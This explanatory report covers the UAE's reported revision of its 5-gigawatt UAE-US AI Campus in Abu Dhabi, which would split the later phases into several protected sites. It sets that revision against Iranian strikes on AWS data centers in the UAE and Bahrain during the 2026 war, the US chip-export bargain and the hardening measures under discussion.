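# The UAE's revision of its 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi AI data center plan after Iranian attacks

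## The planned campus, the companies behind it and the war

The UAE-US AI Campus is a 5-gigawatt group of data centers that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) plans to build in Abu Dhabi with American technology companies. In September 2026, after months of Iranian missile and drone attacks on the Gulf states, Reuters reported in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) that the authorities were quietly revising the plan. Most of the project would probably move from one large campus to several protected sites around the country.

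### What a gigawatt of AI means

A data center houses computers and the power supply, cooling and network connections that keep them running. In an AI data center, most of the computers hold specialized chips, usually from the American company Nvidia. These chips draw so much electricity that the power supply limits how much computing a site can do, so builders give a site's size in watts. Chip counts are harder to compare between sites because each new generation of chips does more work than the last.

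The analyst firm TrendForce estimates that the type of server the partners chose for Abu Dhabi, which holds 72 Nvidia chips, draws about 140 kilowatts. The Times of Israel used that figure to calculate that the project's first 200 megawatts (MW) would run about 1,400 servers, or 100,000 chips. At the same rate, the full 5 gigawatts (5,000 MW) would run about 2.5 million chips. The real number will differ because later buildings will presumably hold newer chips. The research group Epoch AI allows for this in *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) by counting in equivalents of an older Nvidia chip, the H100. It projects that computing capacity will grow about eightfold between the first 200 MW and the first full gigawatt, from 253,000 H100 equivalents to about 2 million.

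At full load, the campus would draw nearly fifteen times as much power as all the UAE's data centers averaged in 2025. Those data centers used about 3 terawatt-hours that year, roughly 2% of national consumption, according to a Wood Mackenzie estimate that Chambers cites in *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026). That is an average draw of about 340 MW. In *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), Zanon estimates that the campus would draw up to a quarter of the country's current demand.

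The chips in an AI data center do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training builds an AI model and uses many chips that must exchange data constantly, so builders like to keep them close together. Inference runs the finished model for users. A single request needs far fewer chips, and operators can spread inference over many sites, preferably near the users, because distance adds delay. When the partners presented the campus in 2025, they talked mostly about inference, to provide fast AI services to the surrounding region, but they did not announce how they would divide the 5 GW between the two uses.

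### The plan of May 2025

US President Donald Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, attended the campus's unveiling at a palace in Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025. In *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the US Department of Commerce described a campus of 10 square miles (26 square kilometers), the largest of its kind outside the United States. Nuclear, solar and gas plants would power it, and it would include a science park. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, would build the campus, and American companies would help operate it. It would mainly serve hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon and Microsoft that run very large cloud computing services. From Abu Dhabi, they could reach nearly half of the world's population within 3,200 kilometers.

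The site is on the outskirts of the city, near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Its location was not publicly known until 2026, when two people familiar with the matter confirmed it to Reuters.

A week after the unveiling, six companies announced the first phase, a 1 GW cluster by the name of Stargate UAE. The name comes from Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank that builds AI infrastructure in the United States; the Abu Dhabi cluster is its first project abroad. Reuters puts the cost of the first phase at $30 billion, while Epoch AI estimates $37.9 billion. The first 200 MW were due in 2026. The joint announcement, which SoftBank Group published as *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), set out most of the division of labor:

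| Company | What it is | Role in Stargate UAE |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | Abu Dhabi AI and cloud company | Leads the project and builds the cluster |
| Khazna | Data center developer within the G42 group | Develops the site for G42 |
| OpenAI | American maker of ChatGPT | Operates the cluster with Oracle and uses its computing |
| Oracle | American software and cloud company | Operates the cluster with OpenAI |
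| Nvidia | American chip designer | Supplies the AI servers (its Grace Blackwell GB300 systems) |
| Cisco | American maker of network equipment | Supplies networking and security technology |
| SoftBank | Japanese technology investor | Partner, with no separate task in the announcement |

Some companies made firmer commitments than others. Cisco joined through a memorandum of understanding, as the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog noted in *Cisco to join Stargate UAE consortium as a preferred tech partner* (2025). Epoch AI thinks G42 will probably own the chips and OpenAI will use them.

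G42 has close ties to the Emirati state. Its backers include Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls the company, is the president's brother and the UAE's national security adviser, and chairs the government council on AI and advanced technology. He therefore has the most say over the campus and a large say in how the country protects itself.

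Plans for the other 4 GW were much less definite. In May 2025 the partners named users only for the first gigawatt, and Emirati leaders were looking for more tenants, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog in *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. By October G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and the chip company AMD, among others, Semafor reported in *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). The 2026 revision mostly affects this later part, which was still being planned and so was easier to change than a site under construction.

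Work on the first phase moved fast. In October 2025, G42 told The National that it expected to finish the whole gigawatt within three years (*Stargate UAE progress*, 2025). Two months later, Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, said that more than 5,000 workers were on the site and that the first 200 MW would be ready in the third quarter of 2026. Kamel, who reported those remarks in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025), gives the campus's area as 19.2 square kilometers, well below the official 26, and does not explain the difference.

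It is unclear whether the third-quarter date was met. In late October 2026, *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (EconoTimes, 2026) still described the first 200 MW as expected before the end of the year. Epoch AI's entry for the site, updated on November 18, showed no computing in operation and listed 200 MW as likely by December. But its newest satellite image was a year old, so the entry is weak evidence of what was running in November.

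### The bargain with Washington

The campus needs chips that the UAE cannot buy without American permission. Washington had restricted sales of advanced technology to the country because of its close ties to China. Under the May 2025 agreement, the UAE would get access to Nvidia's chips and other advanced American technology. In return, it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States, according to Reuters.

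The investment term was unusually demanding. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE committed to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. Read literally, the term requires the UAE to pay for a gigawatt in the United States for every gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, or five for the full campus. This was in addition to an earlier Emirati pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The Emirati fund MGX already held a stake in Stargate.

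The remaining terms addressed American fears that the wrong people would get the chips or access to them. The UAE promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. The two governments would tighten identity checks on customers, and only American hyperscalers and approved cloud companies could use the computing power. The UAE had already made part of the concession on China, having severed all its AI ties with the country in 2023, according to a report by the International Institute for Strategic Studies that DW cites in *How the Iran war impacts Abu Dhabi's AI plans* (2026).

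The official statements did not specify how many chips the UAE would get. Press reports described a preliminary deal for up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* (2025). By the conversion above, that would fill about 1 GW of the campus each year and all of it in five years. Some members of the Trump administration had reportedly become less supportive of supplying the Gulf at all, according to Semafor's *AI tops Donald Trump's agenda in the UAE* (2025).

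The first large license was much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, about a third of what the first 200 MW would need. Al Mubarak was still delighted. In the remarks Kamel reported, he said the country had only a "couple of thousand" such chips at the time. Epoch AI interprets later reports of export agreements as allowing G42, Oracle or both about 100,000 chips a year, and Washington eased its export rules further in 2026. For most of the project's life, though, its pace depended at least as much on American licenses as on construction in the UAE.

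### Why the UAE wants the campus, and why builders came

The UAE's main motive is to secure income after oil. The government wants the country to be a world leader in AI by 2031, and before Trump's visit the education minister, Sarah Al Amiri, named AI and technology as areas in which the country hoped to diversify its economy, CNN reported in 2025. In October 2026, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presented AI services as a possible export business for the UAE, according to EconoTimes. The 3,200-kilometer circle around Abu Dhabi includes the Middle East, Pakistan and most of India, and few of the countries in it have close to this much computing capacity of their own.

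The UAE also plans to use some of the computing itself. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, promised in the joint announcement that the first phase would let every Emirati government agency and commercial institution connect its data to the most advanced AI models. OpenAI said in *Introducing Stargate UAE* that the UAE would become the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide. The Emirati government had been preparing for such uses of AI for years. In 2017 the UAE became the first country to appoint a minister for AI, and in 2019 it opened a university devoted to AI.

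The UAE lacks a strong position in AI models. Fatima Abu Salem, a computer scientist at the American University of Beirut, told DW that much of the region's AI still relies on models and algorithms from elsewhere, which makes the region more a consumer than a producer. The campus suits a country in that position because American companies bring the chips and models, while the UAE provides the site, the power and a good part of the money.

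Those were real advantages in 2025. Mohammed Suleiman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, lists energy, land, the political will to build on a large scale, and a location where capital from East and West meets. He told DW in June 2026 that the war had changed the political risk but not these fundamentals. His list leaves out safety. His colleague Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat responsible for the Arabian Peninsula, told Reuters that the Gulf states had long marketed themselves as safe havens and that the war was an "economic earthquake" for them. Both judgments can be right. An investor in a $30 billion cluster wants cheap energy, empty land and safety, and a missile attack may ruin a reputation for safety while leaving the other two intact.

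### The war since February 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran immediately retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and American bases in the region, and its attacks soon reached cities, airports, ports and oil facilities in the Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain. The UAE said that by May 10 it had shot down 551 ballistic missiles, 29 cruise missiles and 2,265 drones. Iran also largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Gulf, which in peacetime carried a fifth of the world's traded oil and gas. The disruption at sea delayed deliveries of data center hardware, DW reported. Work on the campus continued after the companies added measures to protect workers, people familiar with the matter told The Washington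 Post for *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*.

Iran and the United States agreed to a two-week ceasefire on April 8. Talks in Pakistan a few days later failed, but Trump extended the ceasefire indefinitely and kept up a naval blockade of Iran, as Brennan recounts in *US reads terms of memorandum of understanding to reporters* (2026). On June 18 the two governments signed a memorandum that gave them 60 days to negotiate a final agreement.

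The memorandum began to fail within a week. *The US and Iran have blown past red lines* (Krauss, 2026) traces the collapse to June 25, when an Iranian drone hit a cargo ship in the strait. Iran had warned ships away from a route there that the American military oversaw. It argued that the memorandum left it in control of the traffic, but Washington disagreed. The United States struck Iran a day later, and Iran then fired on American facilities in Kuwait and Bahrain. According to Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026), on July 8 the United States struck 80 targets in Iran, Iran attacked 85 American military sites in Bahrain and Kuwait, and Trump said that the ceasefire "is over". Ten days later, an Iranian deputy foreign minister said that his country had stopped carrying out its side of the memorandum. The 60 days ran out on August 17 without an agreement, and the United States imposed a wave of new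 sanctions the following week.

By early December, talks had stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the first weeks of the war, ABC News reported in *Iran live updates* (2026) on December 7. The United States said it was enforcing its blockade of Iranian ports, and Iran still claimed control of the strait. The fighting had also spread to Saudi Arabia, which by December 6 was trading attacks almost daily with the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that holds Yemen's capital. That day the Houthis hit an office tower in central Riyadh, and a projectile of unknown origin struck a tanker anchored near the strait, according to Nandkeolyar, Pavithran and colleagues in *Middle East War* (2026).

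## Iranian attacks on data centers in the Gulf

Between March and July 2026, Iranian drones and missiles damaged several data centers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in the UAE and Bahrain. The attacks were the first military action to disrupt a major American technology company's data center, according to a Reuters report carried by teiss.

AWS confirmed the first strikes, and outside observers documented later ones in Bahrain. There is little evidence of a strike on an Oracle data center in Dubai beyond a claim of responsibility by Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC).

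| Date in 2026 | Target | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| March 1–2 | Two AWS data centers in the UAE | AWS confirmed that drones struck both directly |
| March 2 | An AWS data center in Bahrain | AWS confirmed damage from a drone strike nearby |
| Later in March | AWS's Bahrain operations | Amazon confirmed a disruption due to the war but named no site |
| April 1 | A telecom company's site in Hamala, Bahrain, that houses AWS equipment | Press reports of missiles and fires; Amazon declined to comment |
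| April 2 | An Oracle data center in Dubai | IRGC claim only; Dubai denied it |
| July 18 and 21 | A data center in Askar, Bahrain, that houses AWS equipment | IRGC claim, satellite images, a conflict monitor's records |
| July 24 | An Amazon data center in Zallaq, Bahrain | IRGC claim, satellite images, a conflict monitor's records |

### The first strikes

The most detailed record of the first strikes comes from the status notices AWS posted for customers. At about 4:30 p.m. UAE time on March 1, objects struck one of its data centers in the UAE, causing sparks and a fire. The fire department cut power to the building, including the backup generators, while it put out the fire. Customers' servers, databases and virtual disks in the building went offline. AWS's early notices described a "localized power issue". The company first mentioned the objects about five hours after the impact, and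 didn't mention drones until a day and a half after it.

That evening the damage looked manageable, because AWS could send most traffic to its other data centers in the UAE. On the morning of March 2, power failed at a second location in the country. AWS posted its first notices about this failure and a failure in Bahrain three minutes apart. That would fit a single wave of attacks, although the three-minute gap is between the notices, not the impacts.

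AWS eventually confirmed that drones had directly hit two facilities in the UAE and that a drone had struck close to a third facility, in Bahrain. All three were damaged, and some press accounts, such as Kahn (2026), describe all three as struck.

AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from the firefighting. One site lost 14 racks of servers, according to internal reports cited in Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*. Fire-suppression systems also flooded equipment there, and the cooling failed. Fourteen racks are a small part of a large data center, so if the figure is right, the drones themselves may have destroyed fairly little computing equipment. Water and the loss of power and cooling may have done much of the harm.

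### Why three availability zones were not enough

AWS divides its cloud into regions, each a group of data centers serving one part of the world, and divides each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers physically separate from the other zones, according to bne IntelliNews's *Amazon Web Services faces power outages in UAE and Bahrain*. Each zone has its own power and network, so problems in one should not spread to the next. The UAE and Bahrain regions have three zones each. When AWS announced the Bahrain region in *Now Open*, it told customers that three zones would let them build systems that tolerate faults and recover from disasters.

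A bank, for example, can run its payment system in two zones at once. If a fire stops one zone, the other takes over and the bank's customers may notice nothing. Some AWS services run across the zones automatically. One is S3, a storage service that many other AWS services depend on. AWS designed S3 to withstand the total loss of one zone, and S3 kept operating normally on March 1 while the first UAE zone was down.

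The design relies on zones rarely failing together. Suppose, for example, that each of three zones has a 1% chance of failing in any given week, independently of the others. The chance that at least two fail in the same week is then 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%, which is roughly once in 65 years. This calculation no longer holds when the failures share a cause. A burst pipe in one building doesn't affect another a few kilometers away, but an attacker who has hit one zone may well hit a second. Greater distance would help little against drones that can cross the Gulf, and AWS has to keep a region's zones fairly close together so that they can exchange data quickly.

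When the second UAE zone failed, several things went wrong at once:

- Storage: with two of three zones out, customers' attempts to store or retrieve data in S3 often failed. The main AWS database service, DynamoDB, also had high error rates. Many other services needed one or both of them to work.
- Spare capacity: after the first strike, customers moved into the two healthy zones, and AWS warned of longer waits for new servers. After the second failure, customers could not start new servers anywhere in the region.
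- Control: the website and command-line tools with which customers manage their systems stopped working properly, just when many of them needed to move their data out.

Servers already running in the third zone stayed up, but some services there failed because they depended on the other two zones. Most customers could not rely on the third zone.

AWS's Bahrain region lost only one zone on March 2, and AWS restored the main server and networking functions in the other two the same day. The region did not become unavailable until April, when a second zone went down. In both countries, the design could handle the loss of one zone but not two. AWS later wrote that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

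### Threats and strikes in March and April

After the first strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published the IRGC's list of "legitimate targets". It included the offices and infrastructure of AWS, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia, as the British defense think tank RUSI notes in *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Later in March, drone activity disrupted AWS's Bahrain region a second time. Amazon confirmed this and asked the region's remaining customers to move elsewhere.

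On March 31 the IRGC threatened 18 American companies (bne IntelliNews, *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*, 2026), including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple (Daily Sabah, *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*). The next day, Iranian missiles struck the Hamala headquarters of Batelco, Bahrain's main telecom operator, and started fires (Al Bawaba, *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle’s Dubai data center*, 2026). The site houses AWS equipment. Amazon declined to comment on any specific strike. It later said that a second Bahrain zone went down in April, so Hamala is an obvious candidate, but AWS has not named the site or the weapon.

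On April 2 the IRGC claimed to have hit an Oracle data center in Dubai and "destroyed" an Amazon facility in Bahrain, according to Xinhua's *Iran says attacks Oracle data center; Dubai authorities deny* (2026). The Bahrain claim may refer to the strike in Hamala the day before.

The Oracle claim is doubtful. The Dubai Media Office, which speaks for the emirate's government, called it "fake news" and denied that the IRGC had attempted such an attack, NE Herald reported. But a day later the office posted that authorities had responded to an incident, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE*. So something may have happened, though not necessarily a strike on a data center. The IRGC had an interest in showing that it could reach its targets, and Dubai's government had an interest in making the emirate look safe. When Reuters summed up the attacks in September, it mentioned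 damage to AWS sites but none to Oracle's.

### The July strikes in Bahrain

The next reported strikes on data centers came in July, as the ceasefire was collapsing. The IRGC said it had "destroyed" the core of an Amazon facility in Bahrain, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026). Iranian state media reported that the IRGC had used cruise missiles, Tom's Hardware wrote. AWS did not confirm the attack on its status page.

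Records from Armed Conflict Location and Event Data (ACLED), a nonprofit that tracks attacks around the world, support these Iranian claims. ACLED lists two strikes on a data center in Askar, on July 18 and 21, and one on a data center in Zallaq on July 24. ICT Business, which reported those dates, says Batelco runs the Askar facility, which hosts AWS infrastructure.

The IRGC also released detailed satellite images of the damage through Tasnim. Images from a party to the war are weak evidence by themselves, so Bloomberg checked them against images from the European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites. The Sentinel-2 images support the claim that missiles hit both sites, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*. Each pixel in these images covers about 10 meters on the ground, which is enough to show damage to a large building but not how much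 equipment survived inside. The images therefore can't confirm the IRGC's claim that the sites were destroyed.

The July strikes changed little for customers because AWS's Bahrain region had been unavailable since April. The strikes may have made recovery harder, since AWS was still trying to restore the region when the missiles hit. Two months later, AWS gave up on recovering the data there, but it did not mention the July strikes in its explanation.

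Accounts differ on how many AWS sites were damaged, partly because AWS's notices do not give facility addresses. AWS has confirmed direct hits on two UAE facilities and damage in more than one Bahrain zone. Since zones are physically separate, at least four sites were damaged. Askar, Zallaq and Hamala may be additional sites or may include the Bahrain sites AWS already counts.

### What customers lost, and for how long

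Kahn reported that the March outages disrupted banking and payments. Ride-sharing and food-delivery services also had trouble. Many of the people affected had probably never dealt with AWS themselves, but their bank or delivery app may run on AWS or buy software from another company that does.

Several of those software companies published their own notices. Snowflake's notice, *AWS*, warned users in the UAE region that they might be unable to sign in, run queries or manage data. Snowflake stores and analyzes data for other businesses, so its outages can disrupt them too.

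Customers that could switch to another region fared much better. Kong, whose software connects applications to one another, had moved all its services to a backup region in the Middle East by March 5, according to its *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). Some of its customers could still expect slower service or errors two weeks later. In *Impaired Cluster Operations*, the database company MongoDB told customers in Bahrain that they could not run their systems, move them to another region or restore them from backups there. It could offer no recovery options for data held only in Bahrain.

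AWS's estimates of the repair time grew longer. On March 1 it expected recovery in the UAE to take hours. A day later it expected at least a day and advised customers to carry out their disaster recovery plans, ideally using its European regions. Around March 10 it was still working on the second UAE zone, which it expected to bring back before the first, according to a message that Securiti passed on in *Major Service Disruption* (2026). On April 30 it estimated that repairs to both regions would take several months, and it suspended billing. Some systems in the UAE were still working normally, but Bahrain was entirely unavailable. Tanna reported that AWS did not respond when Reuters asked whether drones had hit its facilities or damaged them by striking nearby.

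On September 15 AWS announced that it could not restore data that customers had kept only in the first UAE zone to fail or only in the Bahrain region. It was still working on the other two UAE zones. The third had run normally in early March, but AWS now described it as affected too. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, describes the Bahrain region as effectively offline.

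AWS said most customers had moved out of Bahrain before the second zone failed, but did not say how many had lost data. Whether customers lost data depended largely on where they kept their copies. A backup in a second zone protected them against the first strike, but only a copy outside the region was sure to survive what followed. Rules on keeping data within the country can make it difficult for some customers to keep such a copy.

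In mid-November AWS still listed more than 100 services as disrupted in each of its UAE and Bahrain regions. It was replacing the damaged infrastructure in the UAE and had promised an update on that region "in the coming months" and one on Bahrain in early 2027.

### Iran's stated reasons

Iran has justified the attacks both as retaliation and by the military value of the targets. On April 2, the IRGC said it had warned that it would respond to the killing of Iranians by "disabling the terror machine". According to Xinhua, the IRGC described the strike on Amazon as its first action against American and Israeli "espionage" firms, in retaliation for "assassinations". In July, it said the attack on Amazon was a response to American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin, in southwestern Iran.

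The IRGC gave a military reason in its March 31 threat, accusing technology companies of taking part in "terrorist espionage" through intelligence work, communications technology and AI. In July an IRGC spokesperson called the Bahrain targets "a major information-processing asset of the enemy", The Washington Post reported. The IRGC also said that the data centers supported the enemy's military and intelligence, according to The Bridge Chronicle's *Amazon’s Bahrain Data Centers Hit by Recent Iranian Military Strikes*. In these statements, as reported by the press, the IRGC did not identify any military system that ran in the buildings.

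There is little doubt that Iran aimed at data centers from April on, since the IRGC named the companies first and then claimed the strikes. Its intent in March is less certain. RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran aimed at the data centers in the UAE, because it had hit other targets in the Gulf fairly precisely and its drones can easily hit something as large as a data center. RUSI also cites a list of targets published by Tasnim, but this evidence is weaker because the list came out after the strikes, and Iran could have claimed a lucky hit was planned. The two direct hits on different AWS facilities within a day are harder to attribute to chance.

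### The threat to the Abu Dhabi campus

The IRGC threatened the UAE-US AI Campus by name in a video that Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) dates to April 3. In it, the IRGC promised "complete and utter annihilation" of Israel's power plants, energy infrastructure and information technology, and of similar companies in the region with American shareholders. The video then showed a satellite image of the Stargate UAE construction site. According to w.media, the full caption read: "Nothing stays hidden from our sight, though hidden by Google."

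The caption's boast had some basis, since the site's location was not publicly known at the time. The campus is also close to Al Dhafra Air Base, which Iran has attacked during the war, according to Reuters. Iran could hit the campus by accident while attacking the base.

No published report describes an attack on the campus or damage to it. OECD's *Iran Threatens Destruction of Stargate AI Data Center in Abu Dhabi* (2026) recorded on April 6 that no attack had occurred. Five months later, Khazna said it was still on track to deliver the first 200 MW in the fourth quarter, and G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned. Neither company would want to publicize minor damage, but a serious strike on a site with thousands of workers would have been hard to hide.

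Small Wars Journal argued in April that the threat was credible because the IRGC had already struck commercial data centers. The July attacks in Bahrain support that view. But eight months after threatening Abu Dhabi, Iran had apparently not carried out the threat, even though it had resumed strikes elsewhere in the Gulf. It is not known whether Iran chose to spare the campus, preferred other targets or failed to get through the UAE's air defenses.

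## The revised plan: several protected sites instead of one campus

Emirati officials began reviewing their AI construction plans soon after the first Iranian missiles and drones reached the Gulf. Reuters first reported the review about six months later, on September 11, 2026. Almost everything publicly known about the revision comes from that one story.

### What the sources told Reuters

Six people told Reuters, on condition of anonymity, that the UAE was revising the plan. They included a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives briefed on the deliberations. Fewer of them vouched for each detail, and some details were only ideas under discussion.

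| Claim | Sources | How definite |
|---|---|---|
| The UAE is revising the plan for the 5 GW project | 6 | Under way |
| The project will become a network of data centers across the UAE instead of one campus | 4 | Likely |
| The UAE will protect the sites better, with air defenses and some underground building | 4 | Under consideration |
| The redesign includes drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment | 3 | Under way |
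| The first phase will continue at the present site, with some changes against air attack | 2 | Expected |
| Facilities for the most sensitive data will go inside mountains | 2 | Under consideration |
| Builders will use blast-resistant concrete and add backup power and cooling | 1 | Likely |

The sources in the table overlap because they are all drawn from the same six people. There is good evidence that the UAE is revising the plan in some way and that it would spread the computing over several sites. There is much less evidence for the construction details. Sources also differed on air defenses, with some describing them as an option and others as already part of the redesign.

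Reuters listed no Emirati official among its sources, although the list may be incomplete. Diplomats and executives can learn from a briefing where a plan is heading without knowing what Sheikh Tahnoun and his colleagues have decided. Reuters could not determine how close the authorities were to a final masterplan, or how much the changes would affect the cost and schedule. Its story does not give the number, sizes or locations of the sites.

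If the claim about the first phase is right, it limits how much the revision can achieve. Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt, would stay near Al Dhafra Air Base, where it has been under construction since 2025, and only the other 4 GW would move. A fifth of the project's planned power would therefore remain at the site Iran showed in its April video. In the early years, that site would hold a much larger share of the running capacity, because the first phase will presumably be operating before any of the later sites opens.

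### The replies

G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned. It added that the project's specifics were "subject to continuous review" against the security and resilience standards for infrastructure of this size, and did not elaborate. This doesn't contradict the sources, who also expected the part under construction to go ahead, and the continuous review leaves G42 room to change its plans.

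OpenAI said it was working with the UAE on the country's AI vision and making "good progress" on infrastructure and adoption. Reuters quoted nothing from OpenAI about the revision. SoftBank declined to comment. Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and the Emirati advanced technology ministry did not respond.

Within days, other newspapers reported that OpenAI's part in the project was in doubt. Emirati and American officials had presented the company as the first tenant, with plans to eventually take 20% of the complex, the same gigawatt as the first phase. The Wall Street Journal reported in *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) that OpenAI had still not signed a lease. According to the Russian news agency Prime (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suspended its plans to lease the data center. Neither report confirms that the UAE is splitting up the campus,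 but they suggest why it might want to show its partners a safer plan.

### What the $30 billion pays for

Some coverage of the revision gave the wrong price for the plan. Stan (2026) retold the Reuters story for The Next Web under the headline *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, but the $30 billion covers only the 1 GW first phase, the only part that Reuters's sources expected to stay where it is.

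No official total cost for the 5 GW is publicly known. At the first phase's cost per gigawatt, the whole project would cost about $150 billion, including $120 billion for the 4 GW that may move. These figures are rough because chip prices will change and nobody outside the project knows what the new sites would look like.

### The protective measures

Data center companies usually plan for burglars, fires and power cuts. AWS sites have spare power, water and network connections, but their physical security is mainly there to keep out intruders, as Yasir Atalan notes in *The Gulf’s AI Strategy Needs Resiliency*, an analysis for the Arab Gulf States Institute, a Washington think tank. The measures under discussion in the UAE come from military building instead. Engineers call this kind of work hardening:

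- Interceptors are missiles or small drones that destroy an incoming weapon in the air, before it reaches the building.
- Jamming equipment sends out radio signals that drown out a drone's link to its operator or the satellite signals it steers by. It is of less use against ballistic missiles, which can steer by instruments on board.
- Underground rooms put earth or rock between the computers and an explosion. A weapon then has to penetrate that cover, or hit an entrance, a cable or a cooling unit at the surface.
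- Blast-resistant concrete is thicker and more heavily reinforced than ordinary concrete, so that walls and roofs stay up after an explosion nearby and stop flying fragments.
- Backup power and cooling keep the computers running when an attack damages the main supply. AI chips give off so much heat that they have to shut down soon after cooling stops.

Interceptors and jammers are meant to prevent a hit, concrete and rock to limit the damage, and spare equipment to shorten the outage. A site needs more than one of these measures because even a successful interception drops debris. Atalan writes that an interception over Dubai caused limited shrapnel damage to an Oracle building, which may be the incident Dubai's government acknowledged in April. A stronger roof protects against such fragments much more easily than against a direct hit.

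The March strikes on AWS also help explain the interest in backup systems, because water, power loss and cooling failures may have caused much of the damage. A hardened building might have kept more servers running after the same strike.

Atalan's list of necessary measures is longer than the one Reuters obtained. It adds stronger fire suppression, protected routes for fiber-optic cables and clearer coordination with the air defense authorities. Protecting the cables is important because even a data center deep in rock is useless to customers if an attacker cuts the few cables that connect it to them, and the Gulf's links to the rest of the world run largely along the seabed. Reuters's sources may not have mentioned cables, or may not have known of any plans for them.

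### Mountains, mines and bunkers

Most of the UAE is flat desert with no natural cover. Its mountains are in the north and northeast, in the emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, according to Reuters. They are far from the present campus and closer to Iran, so a mountain site would have better shelter but somewhat less warning of an attack.

The two people who mentioned mountains described them as a location for facilities holding the most sensitive data, such as data the military uses, rather than for the whole project. In 2025, the partners had presented the campus as a commercial project, mainly for hyperscalers. Iran has justified its attacks on data centers by saying that they serve its enemies' armed forces, and putting military data on the same site as commercial computing would strengthen that claim. Keeping the two apart could help the UAE protect its military data better and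 make it easier to argue that the commercial sites are civilian.

Companies in the United States, China and Europe have already built data centers underground, in disused mines, Cold War bunkers and caves, according to Reuters. In Boyers, Pennsylvania, the storage company Iron Mountain runs one in a former limestone mine and cools it with water from an underground lake. The Swedish internet provider Bahnhof runs another, called Pionen, in a former civil defense shelter beneath granite in Stockholm. In the Chinese province of Guizhou, the technology company Tencent has put servers in tunnels it dug into a hillside.

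These examples show that computers can run underground for years, but they are less useful as models for Abu Dhabi. None comes near a gigawatt, and none has come under missile attack. Their operators could also count on cool rock, cold water or mild air, while the UAE is hot and has little fresh water. An underground room for military data would resemble what others have already built, but putting several gigawatts of AI chips inside a mountain would be new, and no source has said that the UAE intends to do it.

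The UAE is considering underground construction for other infrastructure too. Paul Griffiths, the chief executive of Dubai Airports, told the Financial Times that the city's new main airport may have some facilities below ground (Warner, 2026, *UAE infrastructure moves underground*). His on-the-record remarks concern a different project in a different emirate, so they don't confirm the plans for the campus, but they make it more believable that the war has changed how the country builds.

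### What has come out since September

By early December the UAE had apparently not publicly confirmed or denied the revision. No tender for a dispersed site seems to have appeared, and no official has named a location. The articles by Stan and Warner both rely on Reuters for their reporting on the campus, and Stan says The Next Web had not independently confirmed the new plan. The number of headlines is therefore a poor measure of how well established the revision is.

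Public descriptions of the project have hardly changed. On October 26, EconoTimes still described Stargate UAE as one gigawatt within a 5 GW campus, much as the US Department of Commerce did in May 2025. This is only weak evidence that the old plan survives, because the outlet may well have repeated an official description that the government has not updated.

Centix Global AI plans a 200 MW AI campus in Al-Ain, an inland city in the emirate of Abu Dhabi near the border with Oman, and has signed a framework agreement for the initial scheme, according to MEED's *UAE firm plans 200MW AI data centre campus in Al-Ain* (2026). The project has no known link to G42's new network, but it shows that developers consider sites of that size worth building in the UAE. It would take about twenty such sites to replace the 4 GW.

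We can infer less from the lack of named sites because secrecy is probably one of the plan's aims. Oracle, one of the partners in Abu Dhabi, is opening more data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. It has become wary of publishing their locations since Iran targeted several data centers in the Gulf, according to *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (Nagraj, 2026). If G42 takes the same view, it could choose new sites and start work without an announcement. The first clear evidence might then come from satellite images or power contracts.

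### The argument for spreading out and protecting the sites

Supporters of the revision point first to the campus's location next to Al Dhafra Air Base, where stray missiles could hit it as well as deliberate attacks. Moving the later phases away from the base would remove the risk of stray hits for most of the project, whether or not Iran considers data centers targets.

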